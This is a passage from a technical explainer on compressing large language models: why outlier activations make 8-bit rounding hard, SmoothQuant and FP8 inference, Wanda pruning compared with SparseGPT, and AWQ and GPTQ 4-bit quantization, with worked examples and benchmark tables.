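Rounding did less harm to models trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. It reduced average task performance by 0.09 percent with a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 1.36 percent with a weight decay of 0.001. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, also reduced the harm, as did training in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values than the older fp16. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made rounding more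 harmful.

The team then used the best settings to train a model with 52 billion parameters. Its average score was 77.31 percent before 8-bit rounding and 77.39 percent after. By contrast, OPT-66B lost about 42 percent of its performance under similar rounding. None of the 6-billion-parameter variants or fully trained models had outlier features as Dettmers and colleagues define them.

Results for other developers' models suggest the same thing. Xiao and colleagues found that plain 8-bit rounding reduced OPT-175B's accuracy on four tasks from 71.6 to 32.3 percent, but BLOOM-176B's only from 68.2 to 64.2 percent. The two models are almost the same size, but BLOOM was trained in bf16 and OPT in fp16.

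Size alone therefore does not make a model hard to quantize, but it is less clear which training choices do. The worst combination that Ahmadian and colleagues tried, fp16 with weak weight decay, reduced performance by 1.73 percent. The accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model of about the same size, fell from 64.9 to 42.5 percent when Xiao and colleagues tested it with one step size per token. Something else in OPT's training or design must have contributed. Ahmadian and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the number of outlier dimensions and the damage from rounding, even after trying other definitions of an outlier.

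Later research has concentrated on the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how to update the weights during training. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) identifies Adam and similar optimizers as a main source of outliers. It describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, a method that replaces Adam with the Muon optimizer and makes two other changes. This method produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, with no extreme outliers, a result that Muon alone did not achieve.

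Most developers have not removed outliers from their models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found dimensions with unusually large activations across most tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, although both models have design changes that weaken or remove some other kinds of extreme values.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest activation in each of 27 models. This maximum ranged from about 100 to 1,000 in the Qwen3.5 family but was about 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had maxima 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. Models with higher maxima tended to have larger errors when the researchers rounded activations to 8 bits using a single step size.

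These maxima do not directly measure how hard a model's linear layers are to quantize. In 22 of the 24 models in the main comparison, the largest value was in the running list of numbers that passes from block to block, which many models rescale before it enters a linear layer. Some of the maxima are also massive activations, which, unlike outlier features, occur at a single token position. The subtitle of *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes their growth to weight decay, but weight decay made models easier to quantize in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues. It is unclear how these findings fit together.

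### SmoothQuant

SmoothQuant, the method that Xiao and colleagues proposed a few months after LLM.int8(), avoids 16-bit multiplication in the linear layers altogether. It divides each input channel's activations by a factor s_j and multiplies the corresponding weights by the same factor. The product does not change, but the activations become more even and the weights slightly less so. The factor is

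s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

where X_j stands for the activations in channel j and W_j for its weights. The setting α determines how much of the difficulty moves to the weights. A value of 0.5 worked for all the OPT and BLOOM models. For OPT-175B, values below 0.4 left the activations hard to round, and values above 0.6 made the weights hard to round.

In the example layer, the outlier channel's largest activation is 20 and its largest weight is 0.2, so with α = 0.5 its factor is √(20 / 0.2) = 10. The input of 20 becomes 2, and the weights −0.1 and 0.2 become −1 and 2. Applying the formula to every channel changes the input from [1, 20, 1, 0.5] to about [0.95, 2, 0.89, 0.55]. Vector-wise 8-bit quantization then gives outputs of −0.401 and 4.534, close to the exact −0.4 and 4.525.

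Unlike LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant needs a calibration set, because it must set the factors before the model runs. Xiao and colleagues used 512 sentences from the Pile, a large text collection. They could usually build the division into the preceding layer's parameters, so it took no extra time.

The fastest version also fixes the activations' step sizes in advance. With OPT-175B, it averaged 66.8 percent on the seven tasks, compared with 66.9 percent for the original model. With OPT-13B, it processed the four 256-token passages in 112 milliseconds, less than half the time LLM.int8() took. Fixed step sizes can reduce accuracy if the user's text produces different activations from the calibration text. On BLOOM-176B, this version lost 0.8 percentage points, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to such a mismatch.

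### 8-bit inference in 2026

People still use LLM.int8() as a quick way to fit a model into less memory. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for bitsandbytes, the library that contains it, lists it as one of three main features. Users turn it on with a single setting when they load a model. Hugging Face's *bitsandbytes* guide still recommends an outlier threshold of 6, but suggests trying lower values for small or fine-tuned models.

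Systems that serve many users generally use other 8-bit methods. vLLM is one of the most widely used serving programs, and its *INT8 W8A8* instructions combine SmoothQuant with GPTQ, using 512 calibration samples. *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026) describes the use of SmoothQuant on ordinary server processors.

On newer GPUs, the usual choice is FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Its most common version uses one bit for the sign, four for an exponent and three for a fraction. The exponent makes the steps between values small near zero and larger for big numbers, so an outlier causes much less rounding error in the values quantized with it. With an outlier of 20, an activation of 0.05 would round to zero if 8-bit integers used a single step size, while FP8 would keep it to within about 6 percent. Dettmers and colleagues expected FP8 to work better than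 8-bit integers, but the GPUs available when they wrote their paper did not support it.

vLLM's *Compression Schemes* describes an FP8 method with one scale for each output's weights and one for each token's activations, calculated while the model runs. This is the same arrangement as vector-wise quantization. It needs neither calibration text nor a separate 16-bit path for outliers.

Hardware support is also moving away from 8-bit integers. Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* notes that vLLM does not support 8-bit integer formats on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and recommends FP8 or a 4-bit format instead. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (Chen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's specifications list the same peak speed for 8-bit integers and FP8 on the H200 and B200, but on the newer B300 the peak for 8-bit integers is only about a thirtieth of that for FP8. It also reports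 that, by default, vLLM loads an 8-bit integer model onto the B300 but stops with an error when the model first runs.

Both formats preserve accuracy well on standard tests. Kadvani and colleagues collected published results for models with 9 to 20 billion parameters, and every 8-bit version scored within 0.77 points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, in which FP8 caused no measurable loss and 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percent.

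Results can still depend on the release. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) tests models on multi-step office tasks. The official FP8 versions of three Qwen3 models did at least as well as the originals, but Meta's FP8 version of Llama 4 Maverick did worse than the original.

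## How does Wanda decide which weights to remove?

Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, and removes the weights with the smallest products. It can therefore keep a small weight on an outlier feature and remove a larger weight whose input is typically small. The name comes from "Pruning by Weights and activations".

### The score and the procedure

Sun and colleagues define the score of the weight that connects input j to output i as

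S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

The second factor is the norm of input channel j over the calibration tokens. With x_tj for the channel's activation at token t, it is

‖X_j‖ = √(Σ_t x_tj²)

Sun and colleagues also tried the sum of the absolute values and the largest value, but the norm tended to work better.

Wanda compares each weight's score only with those of other weights in the same output row. At 50 percent sparsity, it removes the lowest-scoring half of each row, even if another row contains many weights with lower scores. For 2:4 sparsity, it compares scores only within each group of four neighbouring weights in a row.

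The procedure works through the model from the first layer to the last:

1. Feed the calibration passages into the layer and record the norm of each input channel.
2. Multiply the absolute value of every weight by the norm of its channel.
3. In each row, set the weights with the lowest scores to zero.
4. Run the passages through the pruned layer and use the results as inputs to the next one.

Because of step 4, each layer's scores reflect the inputs that layer will receive in the pruned model, including errors from earlier pruning. Wanda needs no gradients, and the remaining weights keep their original values.

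### Pruning the example layer

Suppose the calibration set is the single input [1, 20, 1, 0.5]. The channel norms are then 1, 20, 1 and 0.5, and the scores of the two rows are

[0.9, 2, 0.4, 0.3]
[0.3, 4, 0.8, 0.025]

At 50 percent sparsity, the first row loses 0.4 and 0.6, and the second loses −0.3 and 0.05. This leaves

[0.9, −0.1, 0, 0]
[0, 0.2, 0.8, 0]

With Wanda, the layer's outputs are −1.1 and 4.8, compared with exact values of −0.4 and 4.525. Magnitude pruning gave 1.6 and 0.8. Wanda removed 40 percent of the layer's total weight magnitude, twice as much as magnitude pruning did, but it kept both weights that multiply the outlier input. The larger output error fell from 3.7 to 0.7.

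When only one weight is removed, Wanda's score equals the size of the resulting output error. Deleting W_ij changes output i by −W_ij · x_tj at each token, so the squared changes add up to W_ij² · ‖X_j‖², the square of the score. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) points out that these individual errors do not generally add up to the total error when many weights are removed at once. In the first row of the example, the two deleted weights contributed 0.4 and 0.3, so removing them changes the output in the same direction and the error is 0.7. In the second row, they contributed −0.3 and 0.025, so the errors partly cancel. Wanda's score ignores signs, so it cannot account for either effect.

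### Why weights compete within a row

A Wanda score measures the change in one output, but some outputs matter more than others to the model's predictions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), whose fine-tuning method, *MaZO*, uses the same row rule, explain that this does not change the ranking of weights within a row. Those weights affect the model only through the same output, so its importance multiplies all their effects equally. Comparing weights in different rows would require knowing how important each output is, which cannot be determined from the layer's inputs.

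Sun and colleagues tested the score and the comparison group separately by pruning half of LLaMA-7B's weights in different ways. They did not adjust the remaining weights in any of these versions. Before pruning, the model's perplexity was 5.68.

| Score | Whole layer | One output row | One input channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| SparseGPT's score | 7.91 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
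| Wanda's score | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

Most of Wanda's advantage comes from the score, which reduces perplexity from 17.29 to 7.95 when weights are ranked across the whole layer. Ranking them within each row reduces it further, to 7.26. The last column is the same for all three scores because weights in one input channel share the same activations.

Ranking by row also helped in every OPT and BLOOM model that Sun and colleagues tried. For OPT-6.7B, it reduced the perplexity after Wanda pruning from 15.35 to 11.97. This is slightly odd, because removing the lowest-scoring weights across the whole layer gives a smaller sum of individual errors. Keeping a layer's outputs close to the originals is evidently an imperfect way to preserve the model's predictions.

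The argument about the importance of outputs would explain why ranking weights within each row works better in language models, but it should apply to image classifiers too. In image classifiers, ranking within each row was slightly worse than ranking across the whole layer. Sun and colleagues suggest that the benefit may be unique to language models, but they don't establish why.

### What SparseGPT does differently

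SparseGPT also tries to keep each layer's outputs on the calibration text close to the originals, but it lets the surviving weights change. It uses the second-derivative matrix of the layer's squared output error, which, up to a constant factor, is

H_jk = Σ_t x_tj · x_tk

Each diagonal entry H_jj is the squared norm of channel j. The off-diagonal entries measure how strongly two channels vary together. All rows of a layer receive the same inputs, so they share the same H.

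If the other weights in the row adjust as well as possible, removing W_ij causes a squared error of

W_ij² / [H⁻¹]_jj

This formula comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon. SparseGPT uses it to score weights, after adding a small constant λ to the diagonal of H so that the inverse exists.

Wanda's score follows in two steps. Set λ to zero, then replace every off-diagonal entry of H with zero. Inverting a diagonal matrix only requires taking the reciprocal of each entry, so [H⁻¹]_jj becomes 1/‖X_j‖² and the score becomes

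W_ij² · ‖X_j‖² = S_ij²

Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so this score ranks the weights exactly as Wanda does. Dropping the off-diagonal entries treats the input channels as unrelated. If they were, no other weight could make up for a removed one, so the remaining weights would not need adjusting. Sun and colleagues also describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that uses the error in a layer's output instead of the training error.

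Real input channels are related, and SparseGPT uses these relationships to adjust the remaining weights and compensate for the ones it removes. In the example layer, changing the first row's −0.1 to −0.065 would bring that row's output from −1.1 back to exactly −0.4. Such a correction is always possible with one token, but SparseGPT's calibration set has 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each. The same adjustment has to work for all of them, so it can correct only part of the error.

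Frantar and Alistarh process each layer in blocks of 128 input channels:

1. Choose the weights to remove in the block, using the score above.
2. Go through the block's columns from left to right. After removing a weight, adjust the weights to its right in the same row to compensate.
3. Move on to the next block and score its weights at their new values.

The fixed order keeps the amount of computation manageable. Each row loses different weights, so an exact solution would need a separate matrix inverse for every row, and the computation would grow with the fourth power of the model's width. Adjusting only the weights to the right lets all rows share one sequence of inverses, so the computation grows with the third power instead. The computation for Wanda's score grows with the second power.

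SparseGPT pruned OPT-175B in about four hours on a single A100. At 50 percent sparsity, the model's perplexity was 8.21, slightly better than the original's 8.35, and its average accuracy on five tasks was 70.5 percent, compared with the original's 70.3. Smaller models lost more, with the perplexity of OPT-1.3B rising from 14.62 to 17.46.

SparseGPT can also round the remaining weights in the same pass, compensating for the errors from both removal and rounding. OPT-175B with half its weights removed and the rest stored in 4 bits had a perplexity of 8.29. A 3-bit version made with GPTQ, which takes the same amount of memory, had a perplexity of 8.68.

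### Results on the first LLaMA models

Sun and colleagues ran Wanda and SparseGPT on the same calibration text. On LLaMA-7B, with half the weights removed, Wanda's perplexity was 7.26 and SparseGPT's was 7.22. Wanda did slightly better than SparseGPT on the 13B and 30B models, and both had a perplexity of 4.57 on the 65B model.

Adjusting the weights therefore seems to add little at this sparsity. When Sun and colleagues applied SparseGPT's update after Wanda had chosen which weights to remove, perplexity rose from 7.26 to 7.32. Wanda also needs very little text, since a single passage was enough to keep LLaMA-7B's perplexity below 8.

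On the older OPT models, Wanda did worse than SparseGPT at every size up to 13 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 19.12 against 17.44 for OPT-1.3B. Both were far better than magnitude pruning. When just 10 percent of the weights were removed from Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, magnitude pruning raised its perplexity from 8.59 to 128, while Wanda left it at 8.59.

Wanda's other advantage is speed. Calculating the scores for LLaMA-7B took 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. These times exclude running the calibration text through the model, which both methods have to do. In *Wanda++*, Yang, Zhen and colleagues (2025) timed the pruning process on an H100 at 55 seconds for Wanda and 322 for SparseGPT. In practice, then, Wanda is about six times as fast, rather than the several hundred times suggested by the scoring times, and either method takes only minutes on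 a model of this size.

### Where Wanda breaks down

Perplexity rises quickly once sparsity goes beyond 50 percent or has to follow a fixed pattern. Sun and colleagues report these results for LLaMA-7B:

| Sparsity | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| 2:4 | 42.13 | 11.00 | 11.53 |
| 60% | about 600 | 10.51 | 10.66 |
| 80% | about 100,000 | about 200 | about 5,000 |

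When Wanda removed 70 percent of the weights, the model's perplexity was 84.5. Adjusting the remaining weights reduced this to 29.65, so adjustment becomes useful when many weights are missing, though the result is still far worse than the original model's 5.68. With 80 percent removed, even the best pruned model, Llama 2 70B with SparseGPT, had a perplexity of 25.86.

The accuracy loss at 2:4 sparsity matters most in practice because GPUs can run this pattern faster. On an A6000, it made matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B's linear layers about 1.6 times as fast. LLaMA-7B as a whole ran 1.24 times as fast, taking 251 milliseconds instead of 312, but its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 to 48.5 percent. Larger models lost less accuracy, with LLaMA-65B falling from 67.0 to 62.8 percent.

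### Recovery by fine-tuning

Further training can repair part of the damage. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned LLaMA-7B on C4 in two ways, keeping the removed weights at zero. First, they used LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains additional ones, here equal to about 0.06 percent of the model. They limited this to 12 hours on one GPU. Second, they trained all the remaining weights for three days on four GPUs.

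| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity, 50% | Accuracy, 50% | Perplexity, 2:4 | Accuracy, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Wanda | 7.26 | 54.21% | 11.53 | 48.53% |
| With LoRA | 6.84 | 56.53% | 8.24 | 54.46% |
| With full fine-tuning | 5.98 | 58.15% | 7.02 | 56.19% |
| Original model | 5.68 | 59.99% | 5.68 | 59.99% |

Full fine-tuning recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy in both cases. The 2:4 model gained more points but still ended nearly four points below the original. Sun and colleagues leave open whether more fine-tuning would close the gap.

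Later methods repair pruned models with fewer resources. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) reports bringing pruned versions of LLaMA-7B close to the original accuracy of 59.99 percent. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) adjusts a pruned model one small part at a time, so that each part reproduces its original outputs. On LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, this method matched the perplexity and accuracy of a form of LoRA that preserves sparsity, using 64 times fewer text samples. On OPT-1.3B, it reached a perplexity of 15.60 with 1,024 samples, while fine-tuning the whole model on 131,000 samples gave 15.85.

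### A large pruned model or a small unpruned one?

Sun and colleagues state that large models with half their weights removed are often better than small unpruned models with a similar number of weights. Their own results support this only in part:

| Large model | Accuracy, 50% | Perplexity, 50% | Accuracy, 2:4 | Small model | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 59.33% | 6.15 | 52.30% | LLaMA 7B | 59.99% | 5.68 |
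| LLaMA 65B | 66.67% | 4.57 | 62.84% | LLaMA 30B | 65.38% | 4.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.83% | 5.56 | 55.03% | Llama 2 7B | 59.71% | 5.12 |

With unstructured sparsity, the pruned large model is more accurate than the unpruned small one in two of the three pairs but has better perplexity in only one. The strongest evidence for it comes from MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, where the pruned LLaMA 13B scored 46.0 percent and the original 7B scored 39.9 percent. With 2:4 sparsity, the small model does better in every pair, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

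Counting nonzero weights also makes the pruned model look more efficient than it is, since scattered zeros save little memory or time. The small model is therefore usually the better choice, unless the task resembles MMLU and speed is unimportant.

Two of Wanda's designers took part in a test that also accounts for the amount of training. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained networks of the same reduced size from random weights.

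After unstructured pruning with Wanda and retraining, the model averaged 68.1 percent on eight tasks. Trained from scratch, the same sparse network averaged 61.6 percent with only the 50 billion retraining tokens and 67.2 percent with all 250 billion. The best ordinary dense model of about 4.5 billion parameters, also trained on 250 billion tokens, averaged 67.5 percent. With 2:4 sparsity, the pruned model averaged 66.7 percent, below that dense model.

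Anyone who already has a large model therefore benefits from starting with it, since retraining it takes far fewer tokens than training a small model to the same level. Training a large model in order to prune it gains much less. The pruned model scores 0.6 points above the best dense model with unstructured sparsity, and there is no gain with 2:4 sparsity.

### Later changes to the score and the sparsity

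Yang and colleagues at Amazon and the University of California, Santa Barbara, added gradients to the score. For each block of the model, they measure how strongly the size of the block's output responds to each weight. With G_ij for this measurement and α for a constant, set to 100, the new score is

S_ij = (α · G_ij + ‖X_j‖) · |W_ij|

Wanda++ works on one block at a time, which avoids the memory needed to calculate gradients for the whole model. Between rounds of pruning, it also slightly adjusts the surviving weights to bring the block's output closer to the original.

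On LLaMA-7B with 2:4 sparsity, the new score alone reduced perplexity only from 11.53 to 11.46. The weight changes reduced it to 10.78 with Wanda's own score and to 9.43 with the new score. Applying LoRA afterwards reduced it further to 6.88, compared with 8.23 for LoRA after ordinary Wanda. Pruning took 290 seconds, almost as long as with SparseGPT. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda++ reduced perplexity from 24.83 to 18.32, still nearly three times the original model's 6.39.

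Other successors let some rows lose more weights than others. Mishra (2026), in *F-WANDA* (not the Mishra who co-proposed 2:4 sparsity), notes that multiplying all the scores in a row by the same number leaves Wanda's choice unchanged. Knowing how important each output is can therefore help only if rows may have different sparsities. F-WANDA estimates this importance from gradients and keeps more weights in the more important rows. At 50 percent sparsity, it raised MMLU accuracy from 41.5 to 43.1 percent on Llama 2 7B and from 51.0 to 52.4 percent on Llama 2 13B, while perplexity barely changed. It cannot help with 2:4 sparsity, which fixes how many weights each row keeps.

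These gains need independent confirmation. Each comes from a single run. The paper also lists 2:4 perplexities for Llama 2 7B of 11.53 for Wanda and 11.00 for SparseGPT, the same figures that Sun and colleagues published for the first LLaMA-7B. Their figures for Llama 2 7B were 11.02 and 10.17.

Ilin and Richtárik changed how Wanda scores the query and key weights in self-attention. A model multiplies the outputs of the query and key layers to calculate how much each token attends to the others, so an error in a query matters more when the matching keys are large. Their method, QK-Wanda, multiplies the squared Wanda score of each query weight by the squared norm of the key outputs that the weight's own output is multiplied by. It scores key weights the same way, using the query outputs. It then ranks all the query and key weights in a block together to choose which to remove.

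When the researchers pruned 80 percent of the query and key weights in Llama 2 70B and nothing else, perplexity was 4.55 with Wanda and 3.63 with QK-Wanda, close to the original 3.32. In Llama 3.1 70B, switching from Wanda to QK-Wanda raised perplexity from 4.98 to 18.89, even though it reduced the error in the query-key products from 5.27 to 3.27 percent. Much of the harm seems to come from comparing weights across the whole matrix instead of within each row. Doing this with ordinary Wanda scores also raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 70B, to 17.69, but lowered that of Llama 2 70B. When Ilin and Richtárik pruned half the weights in all the linear layers of Llama 2 7B, using QK-Wanda for just the queries and keys lowered perplexity slightly, from 6.89 to 6.84.

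Sparsity can also vary between layers. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) calculates a separate sparsity target for each layer and then prunes with Wanda. This raised the average accuracy of pruned Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model based on LLaMA, from 42.1 to 53.2 percent. The newer Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 41.1 to 43.8 percent. Before pruning, both models scored above 65 percent.

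*PALS* (2026) sets each layer's sparsity from its largest activations, so that layers with strong outliers lose fewer weights. It suggests that newer models spread their computation more evenly across layers, which would leave little to gain from giving each layer its own sparsity. The gap between Vicuna and Qwen2.5 fits this explanation, but OPT-13B, which is older than both, gained only 3.1 points from layer-specific targets.

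## How does AWQ store weights in 4 bits?

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, rounds the weights of a linear layer to 4-bit or 3-bit integers and keeps the activations in 16 bits. Before rounding, it scales up the weights in input channels with large activations, so that rounding changes them less in proportion to their size. Like Wanda, it treats large activations as a sign that a channel's weights matter.

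### The experiment behind AWQ

Lin and colleagues rounded OPT models to 3 bits with a group size of 128, but kept a few input channels in 16 bits. They chose these channels by the size of their activations, by the size of their weights, or at random. Keeping 1 percent of the channels gave these WikiText perplexities:

| Model | Original | All at 3 bits | 1% kept, by activations | 1% kept, by weights | 1% kept, at random |
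|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

For OPT-6.7B, leaving the channels with the largest activations unrounded undid 96 percent of the damage from rounding. Leaving even 0.1 percent of the channels unrounded, about four in a layer with 4,096 inputs, reduced the model's perplexity to 11.58. Choosing channels by weight size instead barely helped, and for OPT-13B it was worse than rounding every channel. The layer multiplies each weight's rounding error by the activation in that channel, so errors in outlier channels have by far the largest effect.

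Keeping 1 percent of the weights in 16 bits adds only 0.13 bits per weight on average. But mixing two number formats in one matrix makes the matrix hard to multiply quickly, a problem that also slows down LLM.int8(). Lin and colleagues therefore looked for a way to protect the same channels while storing all the weights in one format.

### Scaling a channel before rounding

AWQ multiplies the weights in an important channel by a factor s, greater than 1, and divides the channel's activations by s. This scaling doesn't change the product before rounding, because (w · s) · (x / s) = w · x, but it reduces the error that rounding introduces.

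Suppose that w / Δ lies a distance r from the nearest integer. This distance is between 0 and 0.5 and averages about 0.25. Rounding w then changes the output by

Δ · r · |x|

After scaling, the group has a step size Δ′, the scaled weight lies a distance r′ from the nearest integer, and the error is

Δ′ · r′ · |x| / s

The new distance r′ also averages about 0.25, since a scaled weight is no more likely to fall near an integer than an unscaled one. The step size usually stays the same, because it depends on the largest weight in the group, which is usually in another channel. The average error therefore shrinks to about 1/s of what it was.

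The first row of the example layer, [0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.6], can serve as one group. At 3 bits, Lin and colleagues' formula gives Δ = 0.9 / 2² = 0.225. The weights become 4, 0, 2 and 3, which stand for 0.9, 0, 0.45 and 0.675. The output is 1.69 instead of the exact −0.4. Nearly all of this error comes from rounding the weight −0.1 to zero, which removes its contribution of −2.

With s = 2 for the second channel, the weight becomes −0.2 and its input becomes 10. The weight now rounds to −1, which stands for −0.225, and contributes −2.25. This is the same as storing the original weight of −0.1 as −0.1125. The error in the contribution is 0.25 instead of 2. The largest weight in the row is still 0.9, so the other three weights round as before, and the output is −0.56.

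The error fell by a factor of eight rather than two because −0.2 happens to lie closer to a multiple of the step size than −0.1 does. Such differences average out over many weights.

The formula turns 0.9 into the integer 4, but a signed 3-bit integer only goes up to 3. AWQ software usually avoids this overflow by using zero-point quantization, which stores an offset called the zero point with each group of weights.

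### Why a large factor does harm

If s is too large, the scaled weight becomes the largest in its group and increases the step size Δ, so the other weights round more coarsely. With s = 100, the weight −0.1 in the example becomes −10 and Δ rises to 2.5. The layer stores the important weight exactly, but the other three round to zero, and the output is −2.

Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off by applying the same factor to the most important 1 percent of channels in OPT-6.7B:

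| Factor s | Step sizes that changed | Average new step size relative to old | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 23.54 |
| 1.25 | 2.8% | 1.005 | 12.87 |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 1.013 | 12.48 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.038 | 11.92 |
| 4 | 21.2% | 1.213 | 12.36 |

Doubling the factor from 2 to 4 still reduced the error in the important channels, but the coarser steps elsewhere outweighed this gain.

### The search for the factors

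The full method gives every input channel its own factor, based on the average size of its activations:

s_j = (average of |x_j|)^α

The exponent α is the same for the whole layer. At α = 0, every factor is 1, so the method does no scaling. At α = 1, the factors are proportional to the activations. In the example layer, the channel with the outlier of 20 gets a factor of 2.1 at α = 0.25 and 20 at α = 1.

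For each layer, AWQ does the following:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and record the average size of the activations in each input channel.
2. Try 20 values of α between 0 and 1. For each, scale the weights, round them, and calculate the layer's outputs on the calibration text.
3. Keep the α whose outputs are closest to the original ones.
4. Clip the largest weights, then round all the scaled weights and store them.

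In matrix form, with Q for rounding, W for the weights and X for the calibration inputs, steps 2 and 3 minimize

‖Q(W · diag(s)) · diag(s)⁻¹ · X − W · X‖

Clipping reduces the largest weights in a group to a set limit. This makes those weights less accurate but gives the rest of the group a finer step between stored values. AWQ chooses the limit that minimizes the mean squared error.

Lin and colleagues search over a single exponent because training a separate factor for each channel would require gradients, and rounding has no useful gradient. They found that methods using approximate gradients did not converge reliably.

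AWQ reduced the perplexity of OPT-6.7B at 3 bits to 11.39, the same as keeping 1 percent of the channels in 16 bits. It did slightly better than that mixed format on OPT-1.3B, with 16.32, and slightly worse on OPT-13B, with 10.56.

Dividing by s usually adds no computation when the model runs, because AWQ, like SmoothQuant, can build the division into the operation before the layer. SmoothQuant rescales channels to make activations easier to round, while AWQ rescales them to make the important weights more accurate.

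### Does AWQ keep important weights in 16 bits?

AWQ stores all the weights in a quantized layer at the same low precision, but the important ones have a smaller relative error. The important weights stayed in 16 bits only in the experiment that led to AWQ. Descriptions of AWQ often suggest that it treats a few weights separately, so a reader could easily conclude that the finished method also keeps them in 16 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) states that it "focuses only on a subset of weights". Afrin, Xu and Mastropaolo (2025), in *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?*, write that it "identifies and preserves salient weights", though they go on to mention the scaling.

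*On-Device Qwen2.5* (Xiang, Fernando and Wang, 2025) describes a format for storing AWQ weights, designed for a small programmable chip. Each block holds 512 weights as 4-bit integers, eight 16-bit step sizes and eight 4-bit zero points, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight with padding. The block has no place for weights in any other format. It also leaves out the factors s, because the stored weights already include them.

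Some parts of a model usually remain in 16 bits. Xiang and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5-0.5B from 988 to 444 MB, a saving of 55 percent. Storing every weight at 4.5 bits would have saved roughly 72 percent. The difference probably arose because the token table, a large part of such a small model, was still in 16 bits.

### How GPTQ rounds weights

GPTQ is the method that researchers most often compare with AWQ. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, also try to keep each layer's outputs on calibration text close to the originals, but they do so by adjusting weights to compensate for rounding errors:

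1. Round the first column of weights to the nearest levels.
2. In each row, change the weights that are still unrounded so that they cancel as much as possible of the resulting output error.
3. Move to the next column and round the weights at their new values.

When GPTQ rounds weight w_q, it changes the remaining weights in the row by

δ = −(w_q − Q(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_q

Here H is the same second-derivative matrix that SparseGPT uses, and (H⁻¹)_q is the part of its inverse that links w_q to the remaining weights. Both leave out columns that GPTQ has already rounded. If Q(w_q) is zero, the formula gives SparseGPT's adjustment for a removed weight.

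In the first row of the example layer, with the same 3-bit levels as before, 0.9 needs no rounding and −0.1 becomes 0. To make up for the −2 this removes from the output, GPTQ changes the last two weights from 0.4 and 0.6 to −1.2 and −0.2. The lowest level is −0.9, so −1.2 becomes −0.9. GPTQ then adjusts the last weight to −0.8, which also rounds to −0.9. The output is −0.45, even closer to the original −0.4 than with AWQ.

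But the last two weights have changed sign, so the row would give poor results for other inputs. The example is extreme because it has only one calibration token. Frantar and colleagues used as much calibration text as SparseGPT does, which leaves much less room for such adjustments. Lin and colleagues still argue that GPTQ can overfit its calibration text, and that AWQ is less prone to this because it measures only an average for each channel.

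An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, chose the best weight to round next separately for each row. It took about an hour on an image network with 25 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding the weights in every row in the same fixed order, as SparseGPT also does, was nearly as accurate and much faster. With this and other improvements, they quantized OPT-175B in about four hours on one A100.

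Quantizing OPT-175B to 4 bits with GPTQ raised its perplexity from 8.34 to 8.37, while round-to-nearest raised it to 10.54. At 3 bits, perplexity was 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with round-to-nearest. These tests used one step size for each row, which makes round-to-nearest particularly harmful.

### AWQ and GPTQ compared

Lin and colleagues compared the methods with a group size of 128. They also tested a version of GPTQ that processes the columns in a different order. The table shows WikiText perplexities for three of their models:

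| Method | Llama 2 7B, 4 bits | Llama 2 7B, 3 bits | Llama 2 70B, 4 bits | Llama 2 70B, 3 bits | LLaMA 7B, 4 bits | LLaMA 7B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 5.47 | 5.47 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| Round-to-nearest | 5.73 | 6.66 | 3.46 | 3.98 | 5.96 | 7.01 |
| GPTQ | 5.69 | 6.43 | 3.42 | 3.88 | 6.22 | 8.81 |
| GPTQ, reordered | 5.63 | 6.42 | 3.43 | 3.86 | 5.83 | 6.53 |
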